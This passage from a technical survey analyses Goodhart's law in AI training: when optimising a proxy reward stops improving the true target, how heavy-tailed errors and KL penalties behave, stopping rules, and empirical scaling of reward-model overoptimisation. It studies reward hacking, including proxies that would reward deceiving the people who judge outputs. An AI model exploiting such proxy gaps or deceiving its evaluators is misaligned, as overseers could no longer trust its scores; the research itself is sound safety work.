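This looks like a good proxy over the base distribution, where its correlation with the target is 0.88. Gans reports that the target value averages 0.743 without optimisation and approaches 0.4 as optimisation increases without limit. Putting his numbers into the Boltzmann formula gives the values in between.

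| Strength k | Probability of the third output | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.857 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.850 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.400 |

Weak optimisation mostly replaces the second output with the first, because the first scores 0.14 higher on the proxy. The third output scores only 0.02 higher than the first, so it needs much more pressure to overtake it. Average target value peaks at a strength of about 29 and drops below its starting level at about 121. The rarity of the third output, which is the bad one, gives surprisingly little protection. If it were ten times rarer, it would overtake the first at a strength of about 276 instead of 160.

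A short calculation locates the peak. Let U be the proxy value and V the target value. Differentiating the Boltzmann formula shows that, as k grows, the average target value changes at the rate

average of U·V − (average of U)·(average of V),

where the averages are over the outputs that the optimiser currently produces. This is the covariance of proxy and target, which has the same sign as their correlation. Target value therefore rises for exactly as long as the two are positively correlated among the current outputs. In Gans's example the correlation starts at 0.88, reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative. A correlation measured before optimisation guarantees only that the first small step is an improvement.

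### Independent noise

In the simplest model of an imperfect proxy, U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the target. Suppose V and X are both normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². The probability density of a target value v together with a proxy score u is then proportional to

exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (u − v)²/(2σ_X²)).

For a fixed score u, this is a bell curve in v. Its peak, which is also its average, lies where v/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_X². Solving for v gives the regression formula:

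average V at score u = u·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

If the target and the error have equal variance, an outcome that scores 10 has a target value of 5 on average. If the error has four times the variance of the target, the average is 2. Average target value always rises with the score, but more slowly, which is the regressional failure in Garrabrant's example. With both variances equal to 1, a Boltzmann optimiser that diverges from the base distribution by D nats raises the average target value by √D. Optimising the target itself would raise it by √(2D), so the error reduces the gain by about 30%.

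Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to errors that depend on the target, as long as the two are jointly normal. If their covariance is c, outcomes that score above a high threshold m have an average target value of about

m·(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between proxy and target. So if the variables are jointly normal and positively correlated at the start, target value rises at every level of pressure. Gans's three outputs aren't normally distributed, so their correlation of 0.88 doesn't guarantee this.

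If a proxy U is the sum of the target V and an independent error X, the error doesn't lower the target values that optimisation reaches, even when V and X aren't normally distributed. The Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(kU), which equals exp(kV)·exp(kX). The first factor shifts the target values exactly as optimising V directly would, and the second only adds divergence from the base distribution. This holds whenever both factors have finite averages.

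*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post from 2023, proves a similar result for an optimiser that keeps only outcomes scoring above a threshold t. If the error is independent of V, selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random. For any particular error x, an outcome scores above t when V is above t − x, and keeping only those outcomes can't lower the average of V. Since this is true for every possible error, it is also true when averaged over all of them.

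### When large errors are not rare enough

A guarantee of doing no worse than random selection is weak, and sometimes even extreme selection does no better than random. This can happen when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. Power laws such as x⁻³ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

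That proof is an appendix to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which explains why tails matter. Suppose an outcome's score is 16. If target and error are both normal with variance 1, by far the most likely explanation is that each contributes 8, because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from zero. If both densities instead fall as exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, getting all 16 from one source is about five times as likely as an even split. High scores then come almost entirely from either the target or the error. If large errors are somewhat more common than equally large target values, very high scores will nearly always come from error.

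*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a bounded target with a power-law error. For example, the target could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that is always at least 0.01 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5. The average error would then be less than 0.02, and the correlation between proxy and target would be 0.999.

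| Lowest score kept | Share of outcomes kept | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 150 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

To score 1.1, a perfect outcome needs an error of 0.1 and a worthless one needs an error of 1.1, which is about 400 times less likely. To score 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, which are almost equally rare. The best outcomes have hardly any advantage at that score, so selection is almost random. If the error were exponential, a perfect outcome would have the same advantage at every high threshold, and target value would level off instead of falling, at about 0.9 if the average error were 0.1.

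For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outcomes, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. At a correlation of 0.99, this minimum is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the example above, it gives a minimum of 5%, but target value peaks at about 1.5%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that, as the threshold rises, the average target value of the selected outcomes returns to its level before any selection. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the target and *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and that the target has a sufficiently lighter tail.

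### Why a KL penalty is not a cure

Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, extreme policies can incur almost no penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution. The penalty may then fail to discourage these policies, even though it applies to every departure from that distribution.

Suppose the base policy's scores exceed t with probability t⁻³. Another policy could behave the same way but score above a million once in 10,000 times instead of once in 10^18. Its average score would be about 150 higher, but its divergence from the base policy would be only 0.003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, that much divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations. The new policy behaves as before 99.99% of the time, so if its rare high scores come from errors, the target hardly improves. With a high enough threshold, the gain in score can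 be made arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small.

This proves that the penalty permits such policies, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together, in which case target value might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, or a penalty that developers keep adjusting to reach a fixed divergence.

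A simple example shows how penalising divergence from the base policy differs from capping it. Suppose the target is normal with variance 1, and the error, independent of the target, is 1,000 once in a million times and zero otherwise. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy raises the target by 1 but diverges from the base policy by more than 14 nats. With a cap of 1 nat, nearly all the divergence comes from making the error more common, and the target rises by about 0.01. Without the error, the target would have risen by 1.4 under the same cap.

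Target value can grow without limit under two sets of conditions that Kwa and colleagues identify, both of which require independence and a target with no upper bound:

- For selection above a threshold, the error's tail must be lighter than any exponential. A normal or bounded error meets this condition.
- For a KL penalty that weakens towards zero, both the target and the error must be light-tailed.

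Heavy-tailed error can also be harmless if the target has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case where both follow power laws, and find that when the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between the proxy and the target among the top scores approaches 1.

Changing the measure of divergence can also restrain the optimiser. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee using chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio of new to old probability, minus one. This divergence is about 10^10 for the policy that produces million-point scores one time in 10,000, so even a very loose limit would exclude that policy. But such a limit also prevents rare good outcomes from becoming much more likely. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the limit will probably be useful only if the base policy is already capable.

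### What counts as a strong Goodhart effect?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the effect by the correlation between proxy and target among the top scores. The effect is weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi define it mainly by what happens to the target. They call the effect benign if the correlation falls to zero but the target still reaches its maximum, weak if the target stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the target falls to its minimum. The same case can therefore be weak under the first definition and benign under the second.

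| Case | Target value under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal target, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded target, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded target, independent power-law error | Falls back to its starting level | Strong | Weak |
| Unbounded target, error with the thickest tail where the target is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

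The word "catastrophic" causes similar confusion because Kwa and colleagues use it for a return to the starting level, while Cross and colleagues use it for a proxy that drives the target to its minimum. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending where one started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might read the theorem as a promise of no harm. The reply was that the severity depends on the starting point. For a language model, returning to the starting level would mean that its alignment training had achieved nothing. For a much more capable system, choosing at random from everything it could do might put the world in a random and irreversible state.

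### Errors that depend on the target

When the error isn't independent of the target value, the size of the errors is a poor guide to the damage they do. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the error always averages zero. If the error has variance 4 everywhere, the regression formula applies, and the average target value rises by a fifth of any increase in the proxy score, without limit. If outcomes with target values above 1 or below −1 instead have no error, the proxy is more accurate, but very high scores come almost entirely from overrated outcomes with target values between −1 and 1, so the average target value can't keep rising.

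Kwa and colleagues state that it falls to 0 in the limit. It should approach 1 instead, because an outcome at the top of the middle range needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, and this advantage becomes overwhelming at high thresholds. Their conclusion still holds, because greater accuracy still turns an unlimited gain into a fixed one. The errors on good outcomes had helped those outcomes compete with overrated mediocre ones.

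Dependence between the proxy's error and the true value can also make selection worse than a random choice. Suppose half of all outcomes are worth 1 and the proxy scores them correctly. The other half are worth −1, and the proxy overrates or underrates each by 10 with equal probability. The error averages zero for both good and bad outcomes, but every outcome that scores above 5 is bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average target value of the selected outcomes can fall without limit as the selection threshold rises. In their construction, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every target value, but its tail is thicker where the target value is lower. Raising the threshold therefore increasingly favours outcomes with low target values. Checking the mean and variance of the errors separately at each target value would not reveal the problem.

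Majka and El-Mhamdi's example shows why the overall tail of the error can be misleading on its own. Their target is exponential with an average of 1, and large errors occur mainly where the target value is low. The error exceeds x with probability x^−(b−1), so a higher b means a lighter tail. The average target value above a high threshold m is about m^−(b−1). At a threshold of 100, it is one ten-thousandth if b is 3 and one hundred-millionth if b is 5. The lighter tail gives a worse result here because an error of a given size occurs at a lower target value.

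### Do these results justify a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the tail theorems to argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Some gap between the intended goal and the trained objective is inevitable, so the outcome of optimisation depends on the gap's tail. The gap can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the target's. Because nobody can specify the target exactly, nobody can know the gap's tail or predict when target value will begin to fall. The paper concludes that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default, and proposes stopping training early or restricting model capacity. It acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

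The argument uses a test from one set of theorems to predict a danger established by another. Comparing the tails of target and error is enough to determine the result only when the two are independent, and the worst result is then a return to the starting level. The result can fall below that level only when target and error are dependent, and then it matters most which outcomes have the large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example shows that a thinner tail needn't help.

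Independence is also implausible for most real proxies. If people rate answers from 1 to 10, an answer that deserves 10 can't be overrated, while an answer that deserves 1 can be overrated by 9. A limited scale therefore allows the largest overestimates only for the worst answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that when the target has extreme values but the measure doesn't, the largest overestimates come from the target's worst outcomes. The danger may therefore depend on whether the target has more extreme bad outcomes than extreme good ones, though they describe this as speculative.

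A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a different reason. An expert may usually judge research proposals well, but if a proposal is written to manipulate the expert, its rating no longer tracks quality in the usual way, and the error won't behave like random noise. This makes the theorems on independent error less relevant, but optimisation is no safer, because outcomes can be far worse than the starting level when error depends on quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* could make a stronger case for caution by relying on this dependence directly.

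Developers can sometimes learn something about the tails, because they can observe the proxy's scores even though they can't observe the error. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. Producing even the best example they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, and would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model because the text was so improbable under that model.

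Kwa and colleagues consider this good but indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed. The evidence is specific to the base distribution. When the same reward model scored random strings instead of the chat model's text, the evidence about its tail was ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, which stronger optimisation could make common. Light tails don't rule out overoptimisation either. Experiments have found it in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because error and target are dependent.

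Designers can also impose a light tail by limiting the proxy's range. Researchers working on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping can introduce its own error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Tails are hardest to know when a system changes the environment that people use to judge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender underestimates this habit. Its correlation with the true goal is 0.8, but the version it ranks highest scores 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. The errors appear to be heavy-tailed, though the scoring formula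 makes extreme values likely because satisfaction is almost the reciprocal of a squared distance. The simulation shows how a test on unchanging data could miss the problem, but it can't establish how common such cases are.

Even if the case for a limit is sound, developers can't work out from the theorems where to put it. Unless they can locate the turning point in advance, they can't be sure of stopping before it, except by hardly optimising at all. There can also be more than one turning point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results, which they treat with caution, suggest that with log-normal error (error whose logarithm is normal) the target can rise, fall and then rise again. Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that it must eventually return to its starting level.

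Developers may still be able to notice a turning point as they reach it. Under a Boltzmann optimiser, target value begins to fall when its correlation with the proxy among current outputs becomes negative. In Gans's example the bad output makes up 7% of the total by then, so people who checked a hundred outputs would probably see several copies of it. The policy that exploits a heavy tail once in 10,000 times would be much harder to catch. If an output scores highly on the proxy because it deceives the people who judge it, checking more outputs won't reveal the decline.

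## When does improving a policy by the wrong reward start to do harm?

Gans's language model makes a single choice, and its target value starts to fall once the proxy no longer correlates with the target among its current outputs. A robot or a trading program makes a long series of choices, and each one affects the situations it faces later. Improving such a system by a roughly correct proxy reward usually helps until part of its behaviour reaches a limit, for example when it already takes a useful action every time it can. Any further gain in the proxy must then come from the rest of its behaviour, where the proxy may be wrong.

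### Policies as points

Langlois uses a Markov decision process to model an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The model gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy can assign probabilities to several actions in a state, and its return is the expected total of the discounted rewards.

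A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it takes each action in each state, with the same discounting:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

Suppose a robot starts in a kitchen and walks back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, with γ = 0.9. It leaves the kitchen at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its occupancy for that action is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26. Its occupancy for leaving the hall is about 4.74. The return is the sum of each action's occupancy multiplied by its reward. If leaving the kitchen earns a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, the return is about 5.26.

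The return is a complicated function of the policy's probabilities but a weighted sum of its occupancies. We can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and a reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. The points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and every corner is a policy that never randomises. The shape has no dents because an agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, which puts its occupancies midway between those of the two policies.

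### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to explain why target value often rises and then falls. Two dimensions are enough to illustrate this. Suppose an irrigation controller decides every morning and noon whether to water some plants. Morning and noon alternate regardless of what it does, so its policies form a square, with the share of mornings on which it waters along one side and the share of noons along the other.

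Suppose watering in the morning is worth 5 to the plants and watering at noon is worth −6. The proxy, soil moisture, gives 5 for the morning and 1 for noon. On the square, the target's arrow points 5 across and 6 down, and the proxy's points 5 across and 1 up, so the angle between them is about 62 degrees.

The controller starts by watering half the time and then follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

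| Point on the path | Mornings watered | Noons watered | Proxy per day | Target per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 100% | 60% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | −1.0 |

The path first follows the proxy's arrow. This also raises the target, as it would for any two arrows less than 90 degrees apart, provided the path starts inside the shape. At the edge, the controller already waters every morning, so it can raise the proxy only by watering more often at noon. The path then turns straight up, 140 degrees away from the target's arrow, and the target falls below its starting value.

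A turn isn't always harmful. If noon watering were worth 4 to the plants, the target would keep rising along the edge. If it were worth −4, the target would fall from 2.6 to 1.0 but stay above its starting value of 0.5. That would be overoptimisation, but not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because the final policy would still score higher on the target than the base policy.

With more states and actions, the path can turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The angle between the direction of travel and the proxy's arrow therefore never shrinks, and later stretches are more likely to lower the target.

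The Boltzmann optimiser's path curves inside the corner instead of turning sharply at it. In the irrigation example, target value under this optimiser peaks at only 0.9, when the controller waters on 94% of mornings and 63% of noons.

### How often the target falls

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated environments. These included grids that an agent crosses to reach a corner, grids with a cliff it may slip off, trees of branching choices, and environments with random transition probabilities and up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the target, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies. They optimised each proxy at many levels of pressure.

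The drop measures how far the target falls, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. It is the highest score at any level of pressure minus the score at full pressure. In the irrigation example, the target ranges from −6 to 5, so the fall from 1.4 to −1 is a drop of 2.4/11, or about 0.22.

The target dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In follow-up experiments on random environments, proxies at wider angles tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, though the correlations were only about 0.3 in size. The number of states had no detectable effect.

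The 19.3% figure shows that such drops don't require a specially constructed proxy, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in practice, because people don't choose proxies by mixing random functions. Real training may also follow a different path from steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to approximate steepest ascent roughly, but a commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* thought that training a language model was probably very different from climbing through the space of occupancies.

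### Stopping before any possible target falls

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the target is unknown, but its arrow is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, so the possible targets form a cone around the proxy. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's arrow and the direction in which the policy is about to move. The least favourable target in the cone is at an angle of φ + θ to that direction, so the policy's value under that target falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. A step is therefore safe for every target in the cone if cos φ is at least sin θ.

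The designer can calculate cos φ without knowing the target. It is the proxy gained by the step, divided by the distance moved and by the length of the proxy's arrow. The rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gained / distance moved < sin θ · length of the proxy's arrow.

Under steepest ascent, the left side never increases, so this is the last point at which no possible target has fallen at any step. For the irrigation controller, φ is zero on the first stretch and about 79 degrees on the second. A designer who allows for an angle of 62 degrees stops at the edge, where target value peaks. One who is sure the angle is below 11 degrees can continue to the end.

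For rewards whose arrows have length 1, Karwowski and colleagues give this limit on regret:

regret ≤ diameter of the polytope − distance from the start · cos θ.

The diameter is the most that any such target could vary, and the second term subtracts what the target has gained so far. The proof assumes the target gains cos θ per unit of distance. This holds on the first straight stretch, but after a turn the policy's overall movement no longer points along the proxy, so the target may have gained less than this. Even on the first stretch, the limit can be loose. Stopping at the edge of the square leaves a regret of 3.6, while the formula allows about 9.1 out of a possible 11.

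In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up a lot of target value, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. It often lost value even in runs where the target would otherwise have dropped. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, which suggests that stopping gave a net gain only if the avoided drop was more than about a fifth of the target's full range. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation, so it is only a rough guide. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is more important than performing well.

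The rule protects every target in the cone, so it stops optimisation while most of them would still gain from it. One commenter used the video game *Mario* to argue that the rule would stop too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy rewards moving right. A little optimisation makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit than random button-pressing does, so the reward under a target that favours falling into pits rises at first, then drops when Mario learns to jump. A rule that protects this target has to stop before Mario clears the first obstacle. Another participant answered that a limit on the angle can exclude a target so opposed to the proxy.

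That answer depends on knowing a good limit for the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating one from the amount of training data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. If the real angle is wider than the limit, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule. They also propose collecting more information about the target each time the rule stops optimisation, then continuing with a better proxy and a narrower cone. They prove that this process reaches the best policy if the cone eventually shrinks to nothing.

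### Rewards that never disagree

A proxy that is safe at any strength of optimisation would need no stopping rule. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define such a proxy precisely. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if they don't. In an unhackable pair, one function may score two policies equally when the other doesn't, but switching to a policy that scores higher on one function never lowers the score on the other.

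"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worth less to the owner. The paper concludes that leaving out details is harmless in this setting if all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

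This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans another room scores 0.6. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.5. The owner values these policies at 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

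Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If all policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The polytope shows why. If two arrows are even one degree apart, some direction is slightly less than 90 degrees from one and slightly more than 90 from the other, so a small step in that direction raises one return and lowers the other. The proof needs only a small region of policies with room to move in every direction, so it also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

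With a finite list of policies, there may be no policy in the direction where the two rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues argue that one can gradually rotate a reward's arrow until two policies tie and stop before their order reverses, which gives a different reward that is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in their theorem, which fails if all the policies' occupancies lie on one line. A reward can then only rank the policies forwards along the line, backwards, or all equal, so two informative rewards that disagree at all must be exact opposites.

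Hackability alone is weak evidence that optimising a proxy will do harm. Almost every proxy in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues was hackable, yet about four fifths of the runs showed no drop in target reward. The definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the target. Skalse and colleagues note that training may be very unlikely to produce such behaviour, giving the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They say their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring cases where a gain in proxy reward lowers target reward by less than some amount ε, or counting how many policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

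### From distance to worst-case regret

The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues measure how bad such a reversal can be. They ignore the overall scale of the rewards and two kinds of difference that never change the ranking of policies. One is *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes back the equivalent amount when it leaves. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use is a STARC distance.

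Let J₁ be the return under the target, J₂ the return under the proxy, and d the distance between the two functions. If the proxy ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then

J₁(A) − J₁(B) ≤ U · (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) · d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions. This limits the loss from any change of policy that the proxy approves, including changes that stop well short of the proxy's best policy. There is a matching lower limit. Some pair of policies always loses at least L · d of the target's range, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret within a given environment.

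However, U can be very large. Suppose there is a single choice among a million outcomes, with target values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy matches the target except that it scores the worst outcome just above the best. The angle between them is only about 0.2 degrees, yet full optimisation picks the worst outcome and loses the target's whole range. The upper limit holds here only if U is at least about 290. A designer who knows that the distance is small still has to check whether it is small enough for an environment of that size.

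The angle also counts situations that almost never arise as much as common ones, which can make a proxy look much worse than it does in ordinary use. At the railway junction, the angle between proxy and target is about 97 degrees if all four outcomes count equally, but about 9 degrees if they are weighted by how often the unoptimised controller produces them. In the discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Wentworth objected that Goodhart failures are problems of generalisation, not approximation. A co-author replied that many proxies seem close to the target only on present behaviour and are far from it when measured by the angle. This defends the measure, but it also means that agreement in everyday use doesn't show that the angle is small.

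### What one has to know about the environment

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards holds whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent can reach every state. EPIC, the earlier distance between reward functions, doesn't use the transition probabilities either, so it can give weight to transitions that never happen. EPIC's bound on regret depends on the size of the reward function, which may be far greater than the difference between the best and worst achievable returns.

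STARC distances depend on the transition probabilities, although some versions need only samples of what happens after each action. The extra information makes them more accurate. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

Estimates from samples can still be far off. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a version that differed only by potential shaping, so the true distance was zero. The estimate was 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees between the two arrows. The estimates did put four alternative rewards in the expected order, which is enough for choosing between proxies. But a designer using such an estimate as the limit in the stopping rule would stop much too early.

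The stopping rule needs the most information. It requires the occupancies of the current and next policies and the limit on the angle. Following the steepest path exactly also requires the shape of the polytope, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues therefore approximated the path even in their small test environments.

If a designer calculates these quantities from a learned model of the environment, errors in the model can cause the same kind of failure as reward errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, for a large enough set of policies, a wrong model ranks some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks them all correctly or treats them all as equal. Even for a finite set, there isn't always a different, informative model that avoids such reversals. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead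 an agent can plan while avoiding all but small reversals.

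## What do experiments with language models and learned rewards show?

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs quantities that nobody can calculate for a large language model. Researchers can instead optimise a learned reward and track a second, more trusted measure of quality, though this measure is usually another learned model. In many of these experiments, quality first rises and then levels off or falls. Larger reward models and more data raise the peak. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of the quality reached by optimising it.

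### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers usually start by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into probabilities:

P(a person prefers answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If a scores 1 point more than b, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people actually made.

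The developers then optimise for this score using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### The first measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because tracking the target during optimisation would require a huge number of human judgements. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model to score highly on each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

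Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, d·(α − β·d);
- for reinforcement learning, d·(α − β·log d).

α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β determines how quickly errors in the proxy cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per answer, and the gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n sampling is therefore unlikely to get far past its peak in practice, but reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way.

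Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n sampling, α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β changed. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help.

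Gao and colleagues interpret the two parts of the curve using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional failure affects α, but under the regression formula it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, a proxy trained only on answers where longer was better might keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving quality.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that different optimisers apply, although it works well within a single method.

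A later theoretical result partly explains why d appears in the curves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain in expected reward under the Boltzmann optimiser equals the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, divided by the strength k. For normally distributed scores, this gain is proportional to d. The paper also uses the mean squared error between proxy and gold scores to bound the gap between them, but the bound holds only if the proxy is right on average. A proxy that consistently overrates long answers does not meet this condition.

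The curves have predicted new results over a limited range. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). If the formula held at every distance, the gold score would fall without limit. But a score that eventually levelled off could look much the same over the first 10 nats, so we can't tell from the experiment how far the score would fall. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

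### What more comparisons achieve

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Then

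gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the gain from optimising the target itself, so it would apply even if the developers knew every reward. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so a developer can at most find the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

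Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow as log(pM). Permitting less wastes information in the data, and permitting more adds a risk of overoptimisation with no possible gain.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number of answers. With the smallest proxy and accurate labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

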